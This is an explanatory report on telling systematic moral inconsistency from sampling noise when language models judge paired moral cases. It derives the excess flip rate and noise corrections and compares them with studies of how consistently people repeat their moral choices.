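# Telling systematic moral inconsistency from sampling noise in language model tests

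## What a paired moral test measures

A paired moral test checks whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, judges similar moral cases the same way. A researcher writes a pair of versions of a case that differ only in something that should not change the moral judgment, gives each version to the model, and compares the answers. The verdict is the judgment or choice that the researcher reads off one answer. If the two verdicts differ, the pair has flipped. Studies usually report the flip rate, which is the share of pairs that flip. A high flip rate does not by itself show that the model has no settled moral principles.

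Suppose we ask a model whether Dana did wrong in two versions of a story. In the first, she promised her brother that she would help him move into a flat in Leeds on Saturday, but she went to a concert instead and did not tell him. The second is identical except that the flat is in Bristol. The model answers "wrong" for Leeds and "not wrong" for Bristol. No sensible principle about promises depends on the city, so any principle under which Dana did wrong in the first version also applies to the second. The natural conclusion is that the model applies its principle inconsistently.

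Published pairs look much like this one. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used a language model to make small edits to 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. One edit put "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season" after the first sentence of a story about a relationship. Another added "while we were having breakfast" to a conversation about an inheritance and a house purchase. In both cases, at least three of the four models tested changed their verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose these examples because the verdicts changed, so the examples don't show how often such changes happen.

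Paired moral tests are appealing because researchers don't have to settle the right answer first. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning for a related test, in which models list the morally relevant features of a case instead of giving a verdict. If two prompts share the same morally relevant structure, a competent respondent should pick out substantially the same features in both, and a researcher can measure that overlap without grading either answer. This is useful because human graders are expensive, and a language model used as a grader would need the ability being tested.

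Stability alone proves little. Kilov and colleagues concede that a model producing the same generic text for every case would get a perfect score. A model can also be consistently wrong. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Yanik Guyot, 2025) compared models with people and found that several models were significantly worse than humans at finding the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. That result is compatible with the 2026 study, which compared each model with itself and found that its feature lists stayed largely stable when irrelevant material was added.

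A flip therefore seems to be the more informative outcome, but it reveals an inconsistent principle only if each answer shows how the model treats that version of the case. This condition often fails for language models, which can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

### How a model arrives at a verdict

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps that produce each token. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text.

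The formula contains one adjustable number, the temperature $T$. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The formula divides every score by the temperature, raises $e$ to each result, and divides the value for token $i$ by the sum of the values for all tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gives the same formula and credits the idea to work from 1985. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The top token's probability rises to 0.869 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.453 at $T = 2$. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software usually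 takes the top token every time.

One drawn token can decide the verdict, because the model computes each new token from all the text so far. Suppose the answer about Dana opens with "She". If the next token is "broke", the sentence will probably go on to mention a broken promise and lead to a verdict of "wrong". If it is "had", the sentence may go on to say that she had every right to her Saturday. Chance could produce either continuation even if Leeds had no effect on the answer.

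A pseudo-random number generator makes the draw, so using the same starting value (a seed) reproduces it if everything else stays fixed. On a commercial service, much else can change. For instance, the provider's servers process requests in changing batches, which can cause small numerical differences that shift the probabilities before the draw. A researcher who sees only the answers usually cannot tell whether they vary because of the draw or because the probabilities shifted. For a paired test, both can be called sampling noise, meaning variation between answers to an identical prompt at identical settings.

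The model's answer is a text, which then has to be turned into a verdict. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes this step as a function from texts to actions and lists several ways to build it: a rule that looks for set phrases, an automatic grouping of similar answers, or a second language model that reads the first one's answer. In the main part of their study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models for one of five labels: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is not enough information. In another part, they let the models answer freely and had a second model assign the label. On 59 of those free answers, two human readers agreed with each other 67.8% of the time, but with the second model only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from hedged answers, which the second model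 tended to label "no verdict". Agreement was much higher on whether the narrator was to blame at all. So some flips can come from how the answers are read, and a fine-grained set of labels makes such flips more likely.

A prompt's verdict probability is the chance that the model gives a particular verdict to that prompt, given fixed settings and a fixed way of reading verdicts. Scherrer and colleagues call it the action likelihood. In principle, it is the sum of the probabilities of every text that expresses the verdict. There are too many such texts to list, so researchers estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the verdict appears. A single answer is one draw from this distribution, and researchers identify a flip by comparing two such draws.

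### Why two verdicts differ

Suppose the probability of "wrong" is 0.7 for both the Leeds and Bristol versions of Dana's story, so the city has no effect. A researcher who takes one answer from each version will still sometimes get "wrong" for one city and "not wrong" for the other. This kind of flip is sampling noise. How often it happens depends only on the verdict probability, so it would happen just as often if both prompts said Leeds.

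Now suppose the probability is 0.9 for Leeds and 0.4 for Bristol. Collecting more answers will make the estimate of this gap more precise, but it won't make the gap go away. The model is responding to a feature that should not matter, which is what a paired test is meant to detect. A single comparison can miss it, since the model may answer "wrong" both times.

A verdict can also change for a good reason. If the story mentions that Dana lives in Leeds, moving the flat to Bristol means she would have to travel several hours to keep her promise, and a milder judgment may be right. A stable difference in verdict probability can come from either a justified response to a relevant feature or an unjustified response to an irrelevant one. Repeated sampling can separate sampling noise from everything else, but more data cannot settle whether the remaining difference is a fault, because that is a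 moral question.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, define a coherent policy as one whose verdicts stay the same while the morally relevant features of a situation stay the same, and can change when those features change. Their design varies the wording and the morally relevant features separately. In one scenario, a model monitoring an industrial site must decide whether to intervene in a chemical leak. Rewording the scenario should not change the verdict, but raising the harm, from a contained breach up to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, may legitimately change it.

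Some edits are hard to classify as either preserving or changing a story's content. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also added sentences in which the narrator admits to having reacted this way before, or reports that most friends thought the reaction excessive. If a model then blames the narrator more, they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their design whether it is responding to evidence or to rhetoric. They add that even retelling a story in the third person, which they class as preserving its content, can subtly change how deliberate an act seems or how close the people are to each other.

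The better studies check their pairs before drawing conclusions from them. For van Nuenen and Sachdeva, two reviewers read 100 of the edited posts. Both found the core conflict preserved in all 100, and 94 passed the review overall, but one reviewer marked unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. These changes were small, such as a shift of tone, but even that might change a verdict. Kilov and colleagues had two experts independently judge whether the details added to their cases were irrelevant, and after 30 cases the two agreed almost completely. They also note that stability is meaningless if an edit is too weak to affect any model, so for a stress test they want changes that are irrelevant but still plausibly distracting.

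Kilov and colleagues' results show how easily sampling noise and a systematic response can be confused, even in careful work. They scored the similarity between a model's feature lists for the clean and altered versions of a case, with a maximum score of 1. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the models were tracking the content of the case. But they pooled three answers per version before comparing versions, so there is no figure for how similar two answers to the identical prompt would be. The shortfall from 1 could come from the added distractions, from sampling noise, or from both.

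From here on, a pair means two versions that someone has checked differ only in morally irrelevant ways, except where a study adds relevant context on purpose. Systematic inconsistency means a difference in verdict probability between two versions that should be judged alike. It is a stable difference in how a model applies a principle to like cases, and it remains after sampling noise is accounted for. This report doesn't call it "principled inconsistency" because "principled" sounds like praise and suggests that the model follows some hidden rule about Leeds and Bristol, which no paired test can establish.

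A model free of systematic inconsistency can still give poor advice. If its verdict probability is 0.5 on both versions, it treats Leeds and Bristol alike, but each verdict is random. Libert and colleagues count this as a separate failing, a lack of decisiveness.

### An early case: ChatGPT and the trolley problem

An experiment from ChatGPT's first weeks shows why this matters to people who ask a model for moral advice. The December 2022 chatbot it tested is long out of date, but later work still cites the experiment as evidence that models give inconsistent advice.

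On 14 December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways and began a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it, and they kept three of each kind. Each participant in their study read one of the six answers, presented as coming either from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral advisor, and then judged a trolley problem. In one version, a bystander can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

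The advice moved people in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority judgment. Telling participants that the source was a chatbot made little difference. The effect was perhaps slightly weaker in the bridge version (p = 0.054) and no weaker in the other. Eighty percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the judgments they claimed they would have made still leaned towards the advice they had read. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues had registered that rule in advance, but it means the result describes people who remembered the advice. Ikeda (2024) followed this up in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, with two studies and 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice again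 affected decisions about as much as expert advice did, but it did not affect all decisions and had the least effect on those based on negative emotions.

Krügel and colleagues concluded from ChatGPT's contradictory advice that it "lacks a firm moral stance", and they called the stance that users adopted random. But their prompts differed in wording, and each answer was also a random draw, so either the wording or chance could have produced the contradiction. If the wording was responsible, two people who phrase the question differently will tend to get opposite advice, and each will probably get the same advice on asking again. If chance was responsible, one person can get both answers by asking twice. Distinguishing these explanations would have required many answers to each of at least two fixed wordings.

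## How often chance alone flips a verdict

We can learn little from a flip rate alone. For example, a researcher gives each of two hypothetical models 100 pairs like the Leeds and Bristol versions of Dana's story and takes one answer per version. Both models flip on about 20 pairs.

Model A always gives the same verdict on the same version of a story. Its verdicts on the two versions match for 80% of pairs and differ for the other 20%. Model B's verdicts vary randomly, and the city has no effect on them. It answers "wrong" with probability 0.887 on every version of every story, so its verdicts on a pair differ only by chance. The probability that exactly one of the two is "wrong" is 2 × 0.887 × 0.113 = 0.20.

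Model A's inconsistency is all systematic, but its answers can look the same as those of Model B, whose inconsistency is all chance. On average, Model B answers "wrong" to both versions in about 79 pairs, "not wrong" to both in about one, and flips about ten times in each direction. Model A could produce exactly those counts. Testing more pairs would not help, because both flip rates would only get closer to 20%. The only clue would be if most flips went in the same direction. If 19 of 20 went from "wrong" for Leeds to "not wrong" for Bristol, chance would be a poor explanation, because chance flips are equally likely in either direction. But many tests change a different detail in each pair, so there is no common direction to look for.

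Running the whole test a second time shows the difference between the models. Model A flips on the same 20 pairs again. Each of Model B's pairs has an independent 20% chance of flipping on each run, so only about four flip both times.

| Expected pairs out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip in both runs | 20 | 4 |
| Flip in one run only | 0 | 32 |
| Flip in neither run | 80 | 64 |

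The models and their numbers are the author's own, but medicine has long faced the same problem. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagines a trial in which 1,000 patients try a drug once and it works for 700. The drug may always work for 70% of patients and never for the rest, or it may work 70% of the time for everyone. The data fit both explanations equally well, and Senn complains that researchers habitually choose the first. He recommends giving each patient each treatment more than once. *Response heterogeneity*, a paper on personalised medicine, makes the more general point that researchers must repeat their observations at the level where they claim a difference. For a paired moral test, that means repeating each version of each pair.

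Repeating a test under the same conditions is much easier with a language model than with a person. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a model can answer the same question afresh any number of times, while people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts and doctors cannot undo a treatment.

### From verdict probabilities to flips

Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers "wrong" for Leeds and $q$ the probability that it answers "wrong" for Bristol. The two answers come from separate conversations, so they are independent draws. A flip happens when the Leeds answer is "wrong" and the Bristol answer is not, or when the reverse happens:

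$$P(\text{flip}) = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

If both prompts use Leeds, $q$ equals $p$ and the formula becomes $2p(1-p)$. This is the self-disagreement, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt give different verdicts. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same verdict and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when $p = 0.5$. Ecologists measure a community's diversity with the same quantity, the Gini-Simpson index, which *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (2024) describes as the probability that two randomly selected individuals belong to different species.

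Self-disagreement can account for many flips. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example where a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of a single answer, $p(1-p)$, then averages 1/6. Self-disagreement is twice that, so a model with verdict probabilities like these would flip on a third of all pairs even if it had no systematic inconsistency.

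The natural next step is to subtract the self-disagreement from the flip rate. The two versions may have different self-disagreements, so we take their average, which is $p(1-p) + q(1-q)$:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] \\
&= (p + q - 2pq) - (p + q - p^2 - q^2) \\
&= (p-q)^2
\end{aligned}$$

The excess flip rate is the flip rate minus the average self-disagreement, and it equals the square of the probability shift. If $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.7$, the flip rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The self-disagreements are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. The excess is 0.04, which is 0.2 squared.

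The identity also covers tests with more than two verdicts. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of verdict $i$ on the two versions, then

$$\Big[1 - \sum_i p_i q_i\Big] - \frac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\Big) + \Big(1 - \sum_i q_i^2\Big)\Big] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

The first bracket is the chance that the two versions get different verdicts, and the rest of the left side subtracts the average self-disagreement. *Information as Distinctions* (Ellerman, 2013) proves this for any two probability distributions over the same outcomes. It identifies the left side as a "Jensen difference", citing a 1982 paper by C. R. Rao. Ellerman's earlier *Counting Distinctions* (2009) defines the distance without the factor of one half, so its values are twice as large.

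For instance, a model might blame the narrator, the other party or nobody with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on one version and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the other. Its verdict flips 64% of the time, which is its average self-disagreement of 60% plus 4 percentage points from half the sum of the squared differences. With $n$ possible verdicts, the maximum self-disagreement is $1 - 1/n$. That is 80% for the five labels that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used for Reddit quarrels and 50% for a yes-or-no question, so flip rates from tests with different numbers of labels are hard to compare.

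A simple flip count also gives every change of label the same weight. Moving from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault" seems a smaller change than moving to "the other party is at fault". Ecologists face the same problem with closely related species, and Rao's quadratic entropy addresses it by weighting each pair of categories by how dissimilar they are. A researcher could weight verdicts that way and still subtract the average disagreement within versions from the disagreement between versions.

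Population geneticists routinely make this subtraction to measure how far two groups differ genetically, given that individuals within each group differ too. *Disagreement in FST estimators* (Gammerdinger, Toups and Vicoso, 2020) describes a measure that takes the average difference between groups, subtracts the average difference within them, and divides the result by the average difference between groups. At a site in the genome with two variants, the measure equals $(p-q)^2$ divided by $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, where $p$ and $q$ are here the frequencies of one variant in the two groups. In a paired moral test, the same ratio is the excess as a share of all flips. It is 100% for Model A, 0% for Model B, and about 12% for the pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7. These sources are about species, genes and abstract distributions, and applying their formulas to moral verdicts is this report's own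 step.

### What the raw flip rate hides

A model can have a high raw flip rate simply because it is unsure. Suppose one model answers "wrong" with probability 0.6 on every version, while another does so with probability 0.98 for Leeds and 0.78 for Bristol. The first flips on 48% of pairs even though the city has no effect on it, while the second flips on only 23% even though the irrelevant change of city shifts its probability by 20 percentage points. Ranking the models by flip rate would make the first look more inconsistent.

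Real models differ in how often they repeat their own verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this before editing any posts, and found that one model gave identical verdicts on 96.1% of posts, while DeepSeek V3 did so on only 86.6%. We would therefore expect DeepSeek to flip more often even if the edits had no effect.

They also found that verdicts were most likely to flip after an edit on the posts where a model was least consistent with itself. Some of this would happen even if the edits had no effect, because the flip rate includes self-disagreement. But a verdict may also be easier to change when the model is uncertain. Suppose "wrong" and "not wrong" are the only two tokens in the temperature formula and have equal scores, so each has probability 0.5. At a temperature of 1, an edit that adds 1 to the score of "wrong" raises its probability to 0.73. The same edit would raise a probability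 of 0.95 only to 0.98. So a link between uncertainty and flips can be partly noise and partly a real response to the edits, and subtracting self-disagreement from the flip rate shows how much of each there is.

*Compared to What?* (2026), a medical study, tested whether edits to prompts changed two models' answers by more than each model's own sampling noise. It used 100 cases, with ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. The effects exceeded the noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model. Edits that made the language uncertain or colourful had effects above the noise on every task for both models. Some effects that exceeded the noise were no larger than those of an ordinary paraphrase. In those cases the model's answers depended on the wording, but there was no reason to attribute the change to the particular feature being tested.

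Subtracting the noise leaves an excess flip rate equal to the square of the shift in the verdict's probability, so small shifts are hard to detect. A shift of 10 percentage points adds only 1 point to the flip rate, and a shift of 20 adds 4.

| Probability of "wrong", version 1 | Probability of "wrong", version 2 | Flip rate | Average self-disagreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 18% | 18% | 0 points |
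| 0.9 | 0.7 | 34% | 30% | 4 points |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 48% | 48% | 0 points |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

A 20-point shift means that out of every 100 people who ask about Dana, 20 more are told she did wrong if the flat is in Leeds. In the fourth row, it also changes which verdict the model is more likely to give. But a researcher could easily conclude that there was no shift. In a test of 100 pairs like those in the second row, we would expect 34 flips, compared with 30 from noise alone, and the count varies by nearly 5 from one run to the next by chance.

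An average excess also doesn't show how many pairs are affected. Four points could come from 100 pairs that each shift by 20 points, or from 4 pairs that reverse completely while the other 96 don't move. A model with the second pattern is reliable on most cases and badly wrong on a few, which probably calls for a different repair. Researchers have to examine the shift in each pair to tell the two patterns apart.

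### Estimating the excess from a few answers

So far we have assumed that the verdict probabilities are known. In practice, a researcher estimates them by asking for $K$ answers to each version and calculating the observed rates, $\hat p$ and $\hat q$. Squaring the difference between these rates overestimates the excess on average. If "wrong" appears in nine of ten answers for Leeds and six of ten for Bristol, this method gives an estimate of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09.

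Each observed rate misses the true probability by a random amount. The misses sometimes widen the observed gap and sometimes narrow it, but squaring gives the wide gaps more weight. Miller shows that averaging $K$ answers to a question divides the variance of a single answer by $K$. Since the misses on the two versions are independent, their variances add to the squared shift, and the average value of the naive estimate is

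$$(p-q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K} + \frac{q(1-q)}{K}$$

The last two terms are pure noise, and we can estimate them from the same answers and subtract them. One adjustment is necessary. On average, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ falls short of $p(1-p)$ by a factor of $(K-1)/K$, so the correction divides by $K-1$ instead of $K$:

$$\text{estimated excess} = (\hat p-\hat q)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{K-1} - \frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{K-1}$$

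For the rates 0.9 and 0.6 with ten answers each, this gives 0.09 − 0.09/9 − 0.24/9 = 0.053, so noise accounts for about two fifths of the naive figure of 0.09. The formula is standard in genetics, and *Identifying Genetic Signatures of Natural Selection Using Pooled Population Sequencing*, a study of spruce trees, uses it as the numerator of the ratio described above.

Counting disagreements by hand gives the same result. Ten Leeds answers and ten Bristol answers make 100 possible comparisons, of which 9 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 42 disagree. Among the 45 comparisons within the Leeds answers, 9 disagree, or 20%. Among the 45 within the Bristol answers, 24 disagree, or 53.3%. The average within versions is 36.7%, which is 5.3 points below the 42% between versions. The $K-1$ comes from leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself. These never disagree, so including them would make the model look steadier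 than it is. Gammerdinger and colleagues note that the genetic measure also leaves out comparisons of a DNA sequence with itself. The method extends to several verdicts, and *An Unbiased Estimator of Gene Diversity with Improved Variance* gives the general form.

With one answer per version, $K-1$ is zero, so we can't compute the correction. We can still compute the naive, uncorrected estimate of the squared shift. The squared difference is 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they agree, so its average over many pairs is the raw flip rate.

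The corrected estimate is sometimes negative, even though the square it estimates cannot be. For example, it is −0.047 if both versions give seven "wrong" answers out of ten. Replacing negative estimates with zero would bring back the upward bias, because the negative estimates balance those that are too high. The errors balance only across many pairs, so with so few answers the estimate is unreliable for a single pair and useful mainly as an average.

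How researchers take that average also affects the result. To report the excess as a share of all flips, they can calculate the share for each pair and average those shares, or divide the average excess by the average flip rate. In genetics, Price and colleagues compared the same two human populations both ways in *Estimating and interpreting FST* and got 0.072 from averaging the ratios and 0.106 from dividing the averages. They recommend dividing the averages, because that figure converges on the correct value as the number of genetic sites grows.

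Sometimes no correction is necessary. Miller points out that if a model gives its verdict in its first token and the provider reveals the token probabilities, a researcher can read the verdict's probability directly instead of sampling. This doesn't work for models that reason at length before answering, so repeated answers are the main option for them, and may be worth collecting. Wang compared pairs of models on many standard tests and found that the randomness of the answers usually contributed more to the uncertainty than the choice of questions did. Those tests had correct answers, however, so the balance may be different for moral cases.

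### Why unsigned shifts are never zero

Some studies report the average size of the shift in percentage points instead of counting flips. They average the absolute difference between the two observed rates over pairs. The result is easy to read, but it has the same bias as the squared version. Two observed rates are rarely exactly equal even when the true probabilities are, and these random differences cannot cancel when all are counted as positive.

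The author calculates that Model B, which has no systematic inconsistency, would show an average unsigned shift of about 11 points with ten answers per version, and still between 3 and 4 points with 100. Keeping the signs removes this bias but can hide real inconsistency, because Model A's average signed shift is zero if half of its reversals go in each direction.

Running the unedited prompts twice shows how large an unsigned shift to expect from noise. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports this check for a study of how much an influence placed in the prompt shifts a model's choices. Both runs used the same prompts, a temperature of 1 and eight trials per comparison, but their results differed by an average of 1.1 percentage points on triage decisions and 1.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. An earlier measurement on everyday dilemmas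 was about 2.5 points. These figures are much smaller than Model B's 11 points, probably because each pools many comparisons before the sign is dropped.

The influences moved choices by an average of 15.0, 17.7 and 12.3 points on the same three tests, which is too much for noise to explain. Independent errors add in squares, so removing 1.1 points of noise from a 15-point shift leaves it almost unchanged. The check covered only models that answered without extended reasoning. For those models, an average shift of 2 points on the everyday dilemmas would not have been evidence of inconsistency, because choices shift that much when the same prompt is repeated.

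## People asked the same moral question twice

Psychologists who study human choice met this problem long before language models existed. Amos Tversky wrote in 1969 that people often choose differently when they face the same two options repeatedly. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) build on his remark to separate two meanings of "inconsistent". A person's preferences may vary from one occasion to the next, or they may contradict each other. Many researchers claim to have found contradictions, but Regenwetter and colleagues argue that variation alone could explain much of that evidence.

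### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 of these choices, and participants could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one study, the descriptions gave each patient's expected gain in life from the transplant, number of dependent children, past drinking and past serious crimes. A larger study used other features, such as time on the waiting list and obesity. Six of the choices appeared in every session, once in the smaller study and twice in the larger. To make the repeats hard to recognise, the researchers randomly varied which patient appeared on the left and shuffled the order of the features.

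Three of the six repeated choices were meant to be easy to agree on, and three were meant to divide people. On the uncontroversial choices, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On the controversial ones, they gave a different answer about 10–18% of the time on average, according to the paper's abstract, though its detailed results are nearer 10–15%. Individuals differed widely. The samples were small, because the analysis covers only participants who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers requested, which was 19 of 30 recruits in one study and 52 of 82 in the other.

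These percentages measure how often participants gave their usual answer, meaning the patient they chose more often, so they are not flip rates. Someone who chose the same patient in eight of ten presentations counts as 80% stable, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of those answers disagree, so that person's self-disagreement is about 36%. The measure also overstates the stability of people with no settled view. Someone who tossed a coin for each of ten answers would average about 62% stable, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly.

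Careless clicking probably explains little of the variation. In the larger study, participants had to confirm every choice in a pop-up window, and on the repeated cases they went back to change it in under 2% of trials. Answers were less stable on the choices that participants found difficult. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of how each participant weighed the patients' features in each session, and models from different sessions made significantly different predictions. The researchers suggest that participants may have changed how they made decisions. But models fitted to 60 noisy answers would differ somewhat between sessions even if participants kept making decisions the same way.

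A changed answer may also reflect a legitimate change in a person's moral reasoning. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moral Change or Noise?* that an AI system aligned with people's moral preferences should follow such changes and ignore those that come from inattention, bias or other arbitrary factors.

Answers to dilemmas like the trolley problem change at similar rates. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had participants judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% of participants in that study changed between saying that someone should and should not sacrifice a few people to save others. Such dilemmas are designed to be difficult, but according to a blog post about the study, *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), they were not unusually unstable when the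 researchers compared them with other measures of moral judgment. The post leaves open whether measurement error explains the changes.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also ran a human counterpart of the paired test in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, where the same people judged both wordings. Earlier studies of moral framing had shown each wording to a different group, so they could measure how far the groups' judgments differed but not how many individuals would change their verdict. Some people would probably have changed their answer even to an identical question, so a count of changed verdicts needs an estimate of how often that happens, as it does for language models.

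### A true answer and an error rate

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues separate real differences from noise with the true-and-error model. In the model's simplest form, a respondent has one true answer to each question throughout a session but gives the other answer with probability $e$, the error rate. An error might come from misreading the question, misremembering a detail or pressing the wrong key. The model assumes that errors are independent and that $e$ is below one half. It also allows people to change their minds between sessions. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018) therefore list three sources of variation: true differences between people, true changes of mind, and random error when one person answers the same question twice within a short time.

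Researchers estimate the error rate $e$ by asking the same question twice in a session. The true answer stays the same, so the two responses disagree only if exactly one is an error. This happens with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is the self-disagreement formula with $e$ in place of $p$.

Suppose a respondent disagrees with herself on 18% of repeated questions. If her error rate $e$ is below one half, solving $2e(1-e) = 0.18$ gives $e = 0.10$. She then reads the Leeds and Bristol versions of Dana's story. If she truly thinks Dana did wrong in both, her verdicts will still differ 18% of the time because of errors alone.

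Errors are much less likely to produce the same flip twice. If she judges both versions again, she will answer "wrong" for Leeds and "not wrong" for Bristol both times only if she makes an error on Bristol twice and on Leeds neither time, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0081. The opposite flip is equally likely to repeat, so the chance of the same flip twice, in either direction, is about 1.6%.

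If her true answers are instead "wrong" for Leeds and "not wrong" for Bristol, she will show that flip both times if all four of her answers are free of error, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

| Result of two runs | Truly judges the versions alike | Truly judges them differently |
|---|---|---|
| Same flip both times | 1.6% | 66% |
| Opposite flips | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Flip in one run only | 30% | 30% |
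| No flip | 67% | 3% |

In the earlier example, Model B flipped in both runs on four pairs out of 100. That count included pairs that flipped in opposite directions in the two runs, and counting only those that flipped in the same direction would halve it.

We can use repeated flips to estimate how many pairs a respondent truly judges differently. If every error rate is 0.10, the same flip appears twice in 66% of the pairs judged differently and 1.6% of the pairs judged the same. So if 20% of all pairs show the same flip twice, the respondent truly judges about 29% of them differently. Repetition makes a few real differences easier to see because it lowers the background rate from chance, which is 18% in a single run, to 1.6%. The gap between the two kinds of pair stays at 64 percentage points, since pairs judged differently flip 82% of the time in a single run.

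The criterion works less well for an uncertain respondent. With an error rate of 0.30, the same flip appears twice by chance in about 9% of pairs, and in only 25% of pairs that truly differ.

### When the preference itself varies

Regenwetter and colleagues think a model of a true answer plus error is reasonable for people who answer very consistently. But people often choose each of two options close to half the time, and they find a theory that allows error rates near 50% unsatisfying. In their alternative, which researchers call the random-preference or mixture model, the preference itself varies, so there is no fixed true answer. Someone might give most weight to Dana's promise on one day and to her freedom to spend Saturday as she likes on another, and be sincere both times.

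They illustrate this with a student, Jim, who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice between two of three meeting places. Two thirds of the time, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center. If she had one true ranking and sometimes made errors, the options she chose most often should form a ranking, but hers go in a circle. This happens because she always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her preferences on any given day form a consistent ranking.

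The random-preference model still rules some patterns out. If every momentary preference is an orderly ranking, then for any three options A, B and C,

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

Jim's advisor chooses the alumni center over the coffee shop one third of the time, so her total is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just satisfies the condition. Another advisor chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which no mixture of orderly rankings can produce, even though his choices look more rational than hers because the options he usually picks form a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues tested the condition on many existing sets of human and animal choices and found violations no more often than the roughly 5% expected by chance. A researcher could test moral preferences the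 same way by having people compare three kidney patients two at a time.

### Data that could separate the two views

The two views can predict exactly the same answers to a single question. A respondent who says "wrong" 90% of the time may make an error one time in ten, or may sincerely think otherwise one time in ten. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, distinguishes the views by when preferences can change. In Regenwetter and colleagues' approach, a person draws a preference at random for every choice, while in Birnbaum's, the person's true preferences stay the same throughout a block of trials and any variation within the block comes from errors.

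So we need to repeat the question both within sessions and between them. Suppose someone judges Dana's story twice a day for ten days, and says "wrong" both times on six days and "not wrong" both times on four. That makes 60% of the answers "wrong". If each answer were an independent draw with that probability, the two answers would disagree on 48% of days, and the chance of ten days without a disagreement would be about 1 in 700. A change of mind between days explains the pattern much better, but so does memory, if the respondent recalls the first answer each day and repeats it. Researchers therefore put many other questions between the repeats.

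The larger kidney study had two presentations in each of ten sessions, so its data could show whether people agreed with themselves more within a session than between sessions. However, Boerstler and colleagues combined all the presentations into one stability figure, so their published rates don't show this difference.

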